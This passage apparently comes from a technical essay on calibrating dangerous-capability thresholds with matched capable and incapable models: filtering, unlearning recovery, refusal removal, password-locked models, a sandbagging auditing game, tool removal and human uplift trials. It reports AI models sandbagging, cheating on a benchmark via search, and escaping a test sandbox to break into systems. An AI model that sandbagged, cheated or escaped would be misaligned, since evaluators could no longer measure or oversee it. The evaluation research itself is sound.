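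The strong filter dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. The weak filter was the same in the main stage. In the final stage, it passed the flagged documents to a second classifier and dropped only those also classified as relevant, which removed 4.96% of the documents. The team topped up the filtered data so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens, and trained a model on unfiltered data the same way for comparison.

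This produces a properly matched pair, although the off-case lacks more than hazardous knowledge. In a labelled test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but around half of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. The strongly filtered model must therefore have missed a good deal of ordinary biology. Its general performance fell only slightly, with an MMLU score of 43.21% against 44.92% for the unfiltered model. The released models don't include a sham copy, trained with a similar amount of text removed on an unrelated subject.

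A more precise filter would remove the target capability with fewer side effects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a news story could stay in the training data without its two sentences on disease. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens reduced the models' ability in biology less than removing documents did.

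Token filtering also worked better than document filtering at scale. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and their open-ended answers showed plain ignorance, such as the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

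Another approach confines the unwanted knowledge to a small set of parameters during training, so the developer can remove those parameters later. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that a single training run then gives two models, one with the capability and one without. This would be very convenient for a tester.

Filtering seems to remove knowledge better than dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues also tested smaller models whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of the training data. Compared with unfiltered models, these were only slightly harder to retrain to comply with harmful requests, and they were easier to steer into complying with a few examples in the prompt. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but fails for ways of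 behaving, which a model can learn from almost any part of the data. If so, removing lies from the training data probably wouldn't make a model honest.

### Recovery as a manipulation check

A tester can train the model a little more to find out whether a switch removed knowledge or only hid it. Hidden knowledge should come back quickly, whereas a model that never had the knowledge has to learn it.

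In the clearest version, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to their unfiltered model and then trained it on ordinary encyclopedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The effect of circuit breaking soon disappeared. The articles can't have taught the model the answers, so circuit breaking must have left them in the model. The filtered models' scores did not change under the same treatment.

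Before any retraining, the circuit-broken models scored slightly lower than the filtered ones on the multiple-choice questions, so a tester who relied on the score alone would have chosen the wrong models as the off-case.

The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on closely related biology text, or about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training withstood. O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large amount, and anyone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands. But as a manipulation check, the result is good evidence that the knowledge was missing.

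In their own checks of CUT, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the unlearned models' activations, and these did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for prompts that would extract the answer to one question from each hazardous subject also failed. Neither check involved training the unlearned models further, a test on which this family of methods has done badly.

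Work from 2026 gives some idea of why further training can restore erased knowledge. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) measured weights during recovery and found that training on unrelated material largely reversed the changes made by erasure. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that the format of the text can matter more than its subject. Forgotten answers came back after training on text in the same format about different people or things, but not after training on text about the same people or things in another format. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retrained models on passages that left out the answers to the test questions, and recovery after RMU levelled off by the second pass.

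*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) tried to predict recovery without retraining the model, using a measure of how accessible the forgotten knowledge remained inside it. Models with more accessible knowledge needed fewer steps to recover (a rank correlation of −0.70), but the measure predicted how much would return much less well (+0.35). It might work as a quick screen for bad off-cases, but I wouldn't use it in place of retraining.

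### What counts as slow recovery

A recovery test needs a comparison model. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a secret out of a model and then trained the model on that secret. The secret came back within one to three steps, but the unedited model also needed two steps to reach the same threshold, so the step count is weak evidence of whether the edit removed the secret. Training on background text without the secret never brought it back, an apparent pass, but a classifier could still identify the secret perfectly from the edited model's activations.

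Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that "unlearning" should mean only making a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without a specified set of data. This would make the retrained model the right comparison by definition. RMU and circuit breaking don't meet the definition, and they class both as obfuscation. They say that WMDP measures whether a capability has been suppressed, and that recovery is evidence of leftover knowledge only if a retrained model would not recover in the same way.

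Yoon and colleagues say that when retraining a frontier model for every comparison is too expensive, researchers should name the substitute they used or make a weaker claim. A weaker claim is enough for many safety purposes, because a company may only need its model not to answer. Calibration requires more, because the off-case is supposed to show how a model without the knowledge scores. The strict definition describes that model exactly, and it allows for a retrained model that still answers some questions correctly because the same facts appear elsewhere in its training data.

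Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, show what can go wrong if testers simply look for the slowest recovery. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as the stand-in. One of their models had filtered training data plus regular steps of "suppression", which adjusted the weights to make the removed medical text *harder* to predict. They then counted how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results at about one billion parameters:

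| Method | Added loss on medical questions before retraining | Medical text needed to recover (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 2.09 |

A higher loss means that the model gives the correct answers less probability. The RMU model looks the most ignorant of the four before retraining, but it recovers almost as fast as the model with filtering alone. The suppressed model takes 20 times as long to recover as the filtered one. Such slow recovery is useful for a developer who wants to release a model's weights, but ignorance alone doesn't explain it, since a model that had only missed the medical documents would recover much sooner. A good off-case should recover at about the same speed as a model that was never taught the material.

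The filtered model in the table recovered after only 100,000 tokens, while the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted recovery for 300 million. The first study measured how well the model predicted medical text in general, and the second used a quiz on specialist facts. Predicting general medical text is probably much easier to learn, so recovery times on one kind of test can't be applied to the other.

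### A worked example on WMDP-Bio

O'Brien and colleagues' models are the most credible examples of true on-cases and off-cases, so their quiz scores are a good place to try setting a threshold. The team first checked how well a model could score by guessing. Three larger language models took WMDP-Bio seeing only the answer options, and scored between 50% and 55%. All three picked the right option on 405 of the 1,273 questions. The table gives the scores for those guessable questions and for the rest.

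| Model | All questions (1,273) | Guessable (405) | The rest (868) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Unfiltered minus strong filter | 12.88 points | 24.19 points | 8.52 points |

(The strong filter's scores on the two subsets average to 39.3%, so one of its three figures must be slightly off.)

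The filter might have removed quizzes along with the biology, leaving the filtered models less familiar with multiple-choice questions. To check, the team trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 extra multiple-choice items, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. On the 868 harder-to-guess questions, the unfiltered model gained 2.07 points and the weakly filtered one gained 1.96, so the gap between them barely changed. The team didn't repeat this with the strongly filtered model, but there is no obvious reason it would behave differently.

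The strongly filtered model, which serves as the off-case, still scores about 15 points above chance on the full quiz. Some of this may come from knowledge that slipped past the blocklist, or from ordinary biology that the filter was never meant to remove, but most of it is probably test-taking technique. When the team took the options out of the prompt and checked which of the four answers the model gave the highest probability, its score fell to 24.44%, roughly chance, while the unfiltered model scored 36.34%. This version of the quiz is harder, so it could miss small remnants of knowledge.

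The 868 remaining questions are still partly guessable, because a question was removed only if all three guessers answered it correctly. Subtracting those 405 questions from each guesser's total of correct answers leaves scores of 27% to 34% on the rest. The strongly filtered model's 34.68% is barely above that range, even though the model saw the questions and the guessers did not.

The gap between the models is widest on the questions that can be guessed from the answer options alone, because guessing this way takes some knowledge. In one of these questions, about an enzyme in influenza viruses, the correct option is a true description of what the enzyme does. A model trained on some virology text can recognise it without seeing the question, and the three guessers had presumably been trained on plenty.

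The unfiltered model's score can also fall further on the guessable questions, where it is 48 points above chance, than on the rest, where it is only 18 points above. The strong filter removes about half of that margin in both cases (50% and 47%), so the guessable questions don't detect the missing knowledge any better in proportion. Their scores are more spread out because the questions are easier.

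A model that is good at spotting plausible options could score well on these questions without the hazardous knowledge. Choosing questions by the size of the gap would therefore be a mistake, because it would keep exactly these ones.

A threshold of 45% on the full quiz would sort all three models correctly, but it would also count a one-line program that knows no biology as having hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Setting the threshold at 46.35%, the exact midpoint between the unfiltered and strongly filtered models, would exclude that program by only about a third of a percentage point, which is too small a margin to rely on.

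Raising the threshold doesn't help much either. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the three models tested with the questions hidden, scored 54.67%, which is higher than the unfiltered model's score with the questions shown. Llama probably has some virology knowledge, but a score it can get without the questions is poor evidence of that.

The version without options is a better basis for a threshold because the off-case scores at chance, as a model without the knowledge should, and the scoring corrects for answer length. Its midpoint is 30.4%, although its gap is slightly narrower, at 11.9 points. With either version, the threshold applies only to knowledge a model has without help, since the filtered models could still use hazardous information given in the prompt.

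The table has only one model per condition, so it can't show how much two unfiltered models would differ if the team had trained both. Luck with the questions doesn't explain the 8.52-point gap, which has a margin of error of about 4.6 points with 868 questions.

The team tried two more combinations of the filters. In that comparison, all four filtered models scored between 34.0% and 36.8% on the harder-to-guess questions, while the unfiltered model scored 43.0%. The weakly filtered model had the lowest score of the four, which is a little evidence that differences of a point or two between the filtered models mean nothing.

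The sample has only one on-case because training is expensive. Each model took about five days to train on 128 high-end processors, and the team's contract for all its training runs came to $476,000.

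## Adding a capability: targeted fine-tuning and locked models

A tester can also start with a model that lacks an ability and train it to have that ability. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, takes far less compute than training a model from scratch, so it could supply more on-cases than the filtering studies did. But a higher score after fine-tuning doesn't show that the model gained the ability, because fine-tuning can also raise a score by stopping the model from refusing, bringing out an ability it already had, or teaching it the format of the test.

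| What the fine-tuning did | Fine-tuned model | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| Removed refusals | On-case, if the ability was already there | Has the same ability, so not an off-case |
| Brought out a latent ability | On-case | Has the ability too, so not an off-case |
| Taught a new ability | On-case | Off-case |
| Taught the format of the test | No more able than before | No less able than the fine-tuned model |

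Fine-tuning produces a matched pair only when it teaches the model the capability. A single round usually has several effects at once, so the tester has to separate them.

### Removing refusals

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed only the refusals from Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, either by fine-tuning or, for all but the largest model, by editing out the refusal direction. They then measured each model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio and how often it complied with openly dangerous biology requests. For accuracy, they checked which of the four answer letters the model gave the highest probability, so refusing to answer could not lower its score.

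Accuracy hardly changed. It ran from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, with or without refusals. Compliance rose from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%. The researchers multiplied the two figures:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP-Bio × compliance rate

With compliance at 5%, the smallest model would score about 0.03 and the largest about 0.04, so the largest would look hardly more dangerous even though it already has more knowledge. With compliance at 95%, they would score 0.52 and 0.81. The researchers call the increase from removing refusals the safety gap. It grows with model size, and they found the same pattern in the Qwen 2.5 family.

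The product is useful for comparing models, but it would be a poor scale for setting a threshold. A model that guesses at random and never refuses scores 0.25, far more than a knowledgeable model that complies with one request in twenty. Dombrowski and colleagues call the product a proxy and warn that it may overstate the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones in the quiz. For calibration, it makes more sense to remove refusals from both the on-cases and the off-cases and set the threshold on accuracy alone.

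Fine-tuning also did some damage that the multiple-choice scores didn't show. A judge model typically scored answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points lower after fine-tuning. Editing out the refusal direction barely changed answer quality, so it is the cleaner way to prepare a case.

### Learning the format of the test

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) drew attention to the practice of training a model on the same kind of question that a test contains. This breaks no rule, unlike training on the test questions themselves, which researchers have long agreed nobody should do. Training on multiple-choice questions from other exams, for instance, raises a model's score on a multiple-choice exam it has never seen.

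Researchers compared 56 base models, divided into those released before and after November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention training data of this kind at about that time. For the same amount of computing power, the newer models led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. They then trained all 56 models on the same practice material, and both leads shrank to about half a point, which was not statistically significant.

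To check the explanation, the researchers recreated the lead by giving practice to copies of the older models. These copies outscored the originals by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, and the difference disappeared after both groups got further practice. On two tests, newer models had no lead until the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered options. Since the content of the questions hadn't changed, the newer models had probably become better at handling lettered options, rather than memorised the answers.

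Nine points is large compared with the 12.88-point gap on WMDP-Bio between O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered and strongly filtered models. If a tester fine-tuned a model on virology quizzes and used the original as the off-case, much of the resulting gap might come from quiz practice. A sham copy fine-tuned on the same number of quiz questions about ceramics would be a better off-case. For model comparisons in general, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues similarly recommend giving every model the same practice first.

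Pretraining can also make a model familiar with a test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that chooses pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and matches a strong existing method with about half the computing power. Two models with different pretraining data may therefore differ both in what they know about biology and in how closely that data resembled the test.

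*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) extended the argument to reasoning. Fine-tuned versions of one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model had reported scores averaging 27 points above the base model's. The researchers let every model practise on the benchmark's own questions. They gave each model the correct answer to only one question and, on the rest, rewarded it for agreeing with its own most common answer. This practice almost eliminated the gap. Some of the improvement from practice may be latent reasoning ability, not just format, but in either case the base model would be a bad off-case. Models trained on a stronger model's output kept an advantage after the practice, so they are more credible examples of a new ability.

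Format affects tests of simple facts too. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked facts during a model's training and checked whether those the model could retrieve in one format became retrievable in the others by the expected time. They did in 72% of cases for multiple choice but only 32% for sentence completion. A fine-tuned on-case should therefore have to pass the test in a format that was not used in its fine-tuning.

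### When damaged answers look dangerous

Fine-tuning a model on one format can also corrupt its scores on a test in another. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on harmless material, including school science questions with single-letter answers. They then gave the models 1,840 unsafe requests and used Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content, to judge the replies.

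For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on the science questions rose from 78% to 87%, but the share of replies judged harmful also rose, from 27% to 49%. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share judged harmful rose from 7% to 36%. The researchers read the replies and found that many were incoherent, often just one letter. Llama Guard classed many of these replies as unsafe, even though a reply of "C" can't help anyone build a weapon. The researchers conclude that Llama Guard misclassified incapable replies as unsafe.

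This matters for calibration because a model fine-tuned on school science would be an obvious choice for a sham copy. With a threshold at 40% harmful replies, the original 4-billion-parameter model would pass and the sham copy would fail, even though its training taught it nothing harmful. Moving the threshold would hide this error, but the judge would still need to be fixed.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to another language model, alongside every safety score. High perplexity is a sign that the replies may be gibberish. Reporting it would not resolve every disagreement between safety scores, though. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on school mathematics scored as safer than the original on one set of requests and less safe on another.

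### A new ability or a hidden one

Even after a tester has allowed for refusals and format, a higher score may reflect an ability that the original model already had. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent ability and a missing one can produce identical scores before training. The way a model learns may distinguish them, because bringing out a latent ability should take much less information than teaching a new one. They propose a way to measure that information:

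excess description length = sum over training examples of (loss on the example just before the model trains on it − test loss of the finished model)

Suppose a model is guessing on questions with four options, so its loss is 2 bits per question, and training lowers this to 0.5 bits. If the loss falls steadily over ten examples and then stays level, the loss above that final level adds up to about 7.5 bits. If the same fall takes 10,000 examples, the total is about 7,500 bits. The finished models have the same loss, but the one that needed ten examples probably had most of the ability already. Learning a format shows up as a brief early drop in loss, separate from learning the subject.

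The idea resembles the recovery test for unlearning and has a similar weakness. The result depends on the training method, and a tester would need known examples of both kinds of learning to decide how many bits count as teaching.

The type of fine-tuning also doesn't determine whether a model gains a new capability. Developers fine-tune models on example answers or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough examples can give a model behaviour it could not have produced before, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more likely.

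### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI used fine-tuned models to help decide whether to release the weights of gpt-oss. Releasing the weights would let anyone retrain the model, so in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-funded attacker might. They compared the result with o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its High level in both domains.

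In biology, the worst-case model scored one point higher than o3 on the tacit-knowledge test but lower on OpenAI's other tests. It performed about as well as o3 on average across four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. In cybersecurity, no version of gpt-oss beat o3, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers say these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

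Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the worst-case model beat the estimated expert score of about 20%. In cybersecurity, the original model never refused and browsing rarely helped, so the extra training made little difference.

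The study covers new knowledge less thoroughly. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that further pretraining, such as on documents OpenAI had filtered out for safety, might have improved the model more. They also describe their training data as fairly small and the model's tools as basic.

For calibration, o3 is a known off-case. The argument is that o3 is not High and the worst-case gpt-oss is no more capable overall, so gpt-oss is not High either. The Frontier Model Forum describes this kind of comparison with an earlier model. The conclusion depends on o3 being classified correctly, on the tests measuring what makes a model High, and on the training coming close to the worst case.

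The label on o3 isn't independent of the tests either, because OpenAI partly bases its classifications on evaluations of this kind. A laboratory study with novices would be a better check.

A single off-case can help clear a model, but it isn't enough to set a threshold. If o3's score were the threshold, another off-case of the same kind would have up to a one in two chance of exceeding it.

An on-case would have helped show how much higher a dangerous model scores. ChatGPT Agent was a possible one, since OpenAI had treated it as High in biology since July 2025, but Wallace and colleagues did not include it among their baselines. It would have been a useful comparison but not a certain on-case, because OpenAI's label was a judgement.

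For the biology comparison, the researchers used a version of o3 that does not refuse, but they didn't give it the worst-case training that gpt-oss received. Its score probably understates its best performance, which made the test stricter because gpt-oss had to stay below a lower score.

Tse and colleagues' case for stricter thresholds applies to any model with published weights, so even a correct verdict on o3 would not settle whether to release gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging each release only by how much it adds. A series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, could still reach High.

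### Locking an ability behind a password

Fine-tuning can also hide an ability behind a trigger. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The same weights can therefore be tested in a high-scoring and a low-scoring condition, with the same size, training history and questions. This is a closer match than two separately trained models can offer. Evaluators can also check the switch, since a high score with the password proves that the model has the ability.

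The password changes whether the model shows the ability, which stays in the weights either way. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers to typical inputs, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt gets good answers from it without supplying the capability. For example, the prompt can ask the model to act as a professional translator, but it cannot include a French–English dictionary.

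By this definition, a locked model has the ability with or without the password. Without the password, it is an off-case for tests of normal behavior but an on-case for tests of ability. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests ability, so one that clears a locked model has missed an on-case. Locked models are therefore useful for checking whether an evaluation brings out hidden abilities, but they can't replace filtered models as examples of models that lack the ability.

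In these experiments, hidden abilities were usually easy to recover without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to restore most of the performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Unlocking one ability could unlock others, even ones behind different passwords.

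Poor examples worked less well, no matter how many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning often recovered most of the ability if the researchers could at least recognise good answers and the model's starting answers were not too weak. Fine-tuning is least reliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds what people can demonstrate, which is also when missing it could matter most.

### The sandbagging auditing game

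In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could spot locked models among harmless ones. A red team from the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation FAR.AI prepared five models for the main game. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers that imitated a weaker model unless they received a password. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and Oak only on hacking challenges. Oak's password, an indent of two spaces instead of the usual four in the description of its tools, was easy to overlook.

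The rules based the labels on test scores. A sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one test, and the difference had to be statistically significant. A benign model could not score more than five points below the model it came from, because nobody had a reliable way to tell a lost ability from a hidden one. The red team had to leave two benign models out of the hacking test because fine-tuning had lowered their scores on it by about 10 points.

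A blue team that did not know the labels classified one of the five models correctly using prompts, transcripts and readings of the models' activations. When the organisers allowed it to train the models, it classified two correctly. One correct worked example per test was enough to restore Cedar's performance. Later analysis showed that the same method would have exposed Oak, but the blue team had run out of time to train Oak on hacking challenges.

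Classifying a model as a sandbagger when a little training raises its score by more than some threshold would misclassify some models, because the gains of sandbaggers and benign models overlapped. Training on one example raised the score of a benign model called Baobab by 10 points on a hard science test, and that of the blue team's trusted reference model by 10 points on a set of reasoning problems. On noughts and crosses, almost any model could reach nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the model could copy the winning moves from the example.

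Even when a model is known to sandbag, its gain from training can be a poor measure of how much ability it was hiding. Training raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points, while its password raised it by only 13. The difference may include practice with the task, or ability that the model did not show even with the password. A model's score with its password is therefore a lower limit on what it can do.

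The game involved one blue team and ten models, including five simpler ones from a practice round. Taylor and colleagues say this sample is too small to estimate detection rates or offer statistical guarantees. Both sandbagging models in the main game also came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B. Even if they were independent, two successes out of two would be compatible with a method that fails 78% of the time.

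The locked models may also be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms for reasons of its own. The red team trained the underperformance in directly, so Cedar and Oak did not need to reason about when to underperform. A model that does reason about it might reveal this in its written reasoning, but it might also adapt by performing well on tasks that look like training and still underperforming elsewhere. A few worked examples might then not bring out its full ability.

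## Removing tools or supplying the missing information

Filtering, unlearning and fine-tuning all change a model's weights. A tester can instead keep the weights fixed and change the tools or information the model has, for example by turning off web search or code execution. The two conditions then match more closely than with any other switch. They share the same weights and tasks, so neither training damage nor a different base model can explain a change in the score. The tester can also turn the tool back on and repeat the run as often as necessary.

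Because the tasks stay the same, the tester can compare each one with itself. Suppose a model completes 90 of 200 tasks without search and 120 with it, having gained 40 tasks and lost 10. Only those 50 tasks carry information about the effect of search, and a standard test weighs the gains against the losses:

z = (tasks gained − tasks lost) / √(tasks gained + tasks lost)

z is 30/√50, or about 4.2. If search made no difference, z would rarely exceed 2. Treating the two runs as separate samples of tasks would give a z of only about 3.0.

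Taking away a model's search engine doesn't remove what the model already knows. Comparing the system with and without it shows what the whole system can do, which may not be what the threshold is about. One of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical capability in cybersecurity is that a model can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks". No model can execute anything without a tool for running commands, so removing that tool creates a real off-case for this condition, but not for a threshold on hacking knowledge.

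Different thresholds need different comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses two levels for chemical and biological risk. A model at the lower level could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, which suggests comparing people with and without the model. At the higher level, it could replace rare experts, so the natural comparison is between an expert and the model with an expert's tools.

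### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues trained models on data filtered to remove most text on biological threats, and their results show how much an evaluation's verdict can depend on whether the model has access to the missing information. They used a language model to turn 1,000 abstracts of biology papers into multiple-choice questions. Each question was meant to be answerable by an expert without the paper, and hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models then took the test "closed-book", with the question alone, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

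The filtered models did well on the open-book version, as the unfiltered model did. The same weights are therefore an off-case without search and an on-case with it, at least if the search finds the right passage. The test supplies the passage, so it doesn't measure whether search would find it. Answering also takes little more than careful reading, so a good open-book score is weak evidence that the model could use the information in a laboratory.

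Models that had undergone circuit breaking often failed even with the answer in front of them, which ignorance can't explain. (No model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it on the subject and supplied the passage.)

O'Brien and colleagues add that someone who can give a model a search tool can usually search without the model, so the model may add little. If the threshold concerns the danger the model adds, the right off-case is a person with a search engine but no model.

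### Crossing knowledge with tools

A model may score low without tools because it lacks the knowledge or because it has the knowledge but no way to apply it. To tell these apart, a tester needs to run the model with and without the knowledge, and in each case with and without the tool. The scores in this table are invented. The first task is a quiz on specialist facts, and the second is an analysis of genetic data.

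| Task and tool | Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz, web search | Knowledge present | 70% | 78% | 8 points |
| Quiz, web search | Knowledge absent | 35% | 75% | 40 points |
| Analysis, running code | Knowledge present | 30% | 75% | 45 points |
| Analysis, running code | Knowledge absent | 28% | 33% | 5 points |

The interaction measures how much the effect of the tool depends on knowledge:

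interaction = gain with knowledge present − gain with knowledge absent

For the quiz, the interaction is 8 − 40 = −32 points. The ignorant model gains more because search can supply the knowledge it lacks, so its 35% score without search was due to ignorance. For the analysis, the interaction is 45 − 5 = +40 points because the task requires both knowledge and code. Without code, the two models score almost the same, and a tester who saw only those scores might call both ignorant. When both can run code, only the ignorant model still fails.

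The quiz also shows that a threshold set under one condition may not work under another. Without search, a cut-off around 52% separates the model that has the knowledge from the filtered model, which lacks it. With search, their scores differ by three points. A cut-off for knowledge therefore has to come from the closed-book run. For a product that includes search, the filtered model counts as an on-case.

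Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating a simple difference because an interaction combines the errors of four scores. With 1,000 questions in each condition, the margin of error for the −32-point interaction would be about 5.5 points, and usually less if every condition uses the same questions. A ceiling can also produce a false interaction, since a model that already scores 97% has almost no room to gain. Comparing log-odds instead of percentages helps, and the interaction in the quiz example is still clearly negative on that scale.

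### Published scores with and without tools

*Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the model's scores on the test of the same name, which has 2,500 questions at the frontier of human knowledge. The model scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, a net gain of nearly 200 correct answers.

The second condition combined web search, code execution and a working budget of up to 3 million tokens, so the result doesn't show how much of the 7.9 points came from search. Testers could use a sham intervention here too, such as a search tool that returns only pages about ceramics. The model would have the same number of steps and the same encouragement to look things up, but no relevant information.

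A model with search can also find the test's answers. Anthropic blocked sources known to discuss the questions, had another model review the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if the tested model had found it in such a source. For an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) lowered the with-tools score from 53.1% to 53.0% after finding three more cases of cheating with better detection.

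A threshold set from one model's scores with and without tools can fail on another model. A cut-off at 60% would separate Mythos Preview with tools from Mythos Preview without them, but it would misclassify Opus 4.6 with tools, which scores 3.8 points lower than Mythos Preview without them.

### When removing a tool changes nothing

Mythos Preview can evidently answer most of these questions from memory and reasoning, so its score should not collapse without search. But if a task is supposed to *require* a tool and the score stays the same without it, the model probably has another way to solve the task. It may have memorised the answers in training, or the questions may reveal them, as many on WMDP-Bio do.

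The model may also have found its own replacement for the tool. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* reports that OpenAI models under evaluation in July 2026 escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet, broke into systems at Hugging Face and obtained information that helped them cheat. If the tester recorded such a run as "no internet", its score would be a mislabelled on-case. Network logs are therefore a better manipulation check than the test's settings.

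There may also be an innocent explanation. The model may never have used the tool, which a tester can check in the transcripts, or it may have failed nearly every task both with and without it. To rule out hidden ways to get the answers, a tester can add a few tasks whose answer is a random string stored where only the tool can read it. If the model gives the string without the tool, it must have obtained it some other way.

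### People with and without a model

In a human uplift trial, the person is the system and the model is the tool. Researchers assign some people to work with a model and others to work without it, then compare how well they do. This is much closer to OpenAI's definition of High than a quiz is.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks in a laboratory to work through tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and 77 also had the leading models of summer 2025. Of those 77, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without models (6.6%). Pooling all the tasks after the fact gave a more sensitive estimate, a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical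 task with models (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

Computer-based tasks gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did even better, so the novices weren't using them to their full potential.

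Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the notebooks and chat transcripts for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and showed that part of the laboratory result came from bad advice from the models. One task involved choosing DNA fragments from a bank and joining them. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the right fragments, but many had also requested wrong ones. Only 29 went on to use both the right fragments and the right method, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded at the hands-on step. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so the trial is better evidence about mid-2025 models than about whether laboratory skill is a permanent barrier.

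### Turning uplift into a threshold

A tester who wants to anchor a threshold in these trials would first choose how much uplift is too much. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define uplift as a ratio:

U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

They give U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future laboratory result showed the same fivefold uplift. This is still opinion, but it concerns risk rather than a quiz score.

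The trials then supply the labels. With the limit at 5, the models in the laboratory trial are off-cases for laboratory work, because the top of the interval, 2.62, is below the limit. For computer-based tasks, the interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, which includes the limit, so models of the same generation have no clear label. The tester would give the labelled models an automated test and set the threshold between the two groups' scores.

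This could move existing thresholds substantially. METR (2026), an evaluation organisation that helped run the laboratory trial, reports that OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It would therefore pass a threshold set at a good virologist's score. That threshold probably gives a false positive for models of o3's generation if the concern is fivefold uplift in the laboratory, but a developer worried about a 1.4-fold increase could reasonably keep it.

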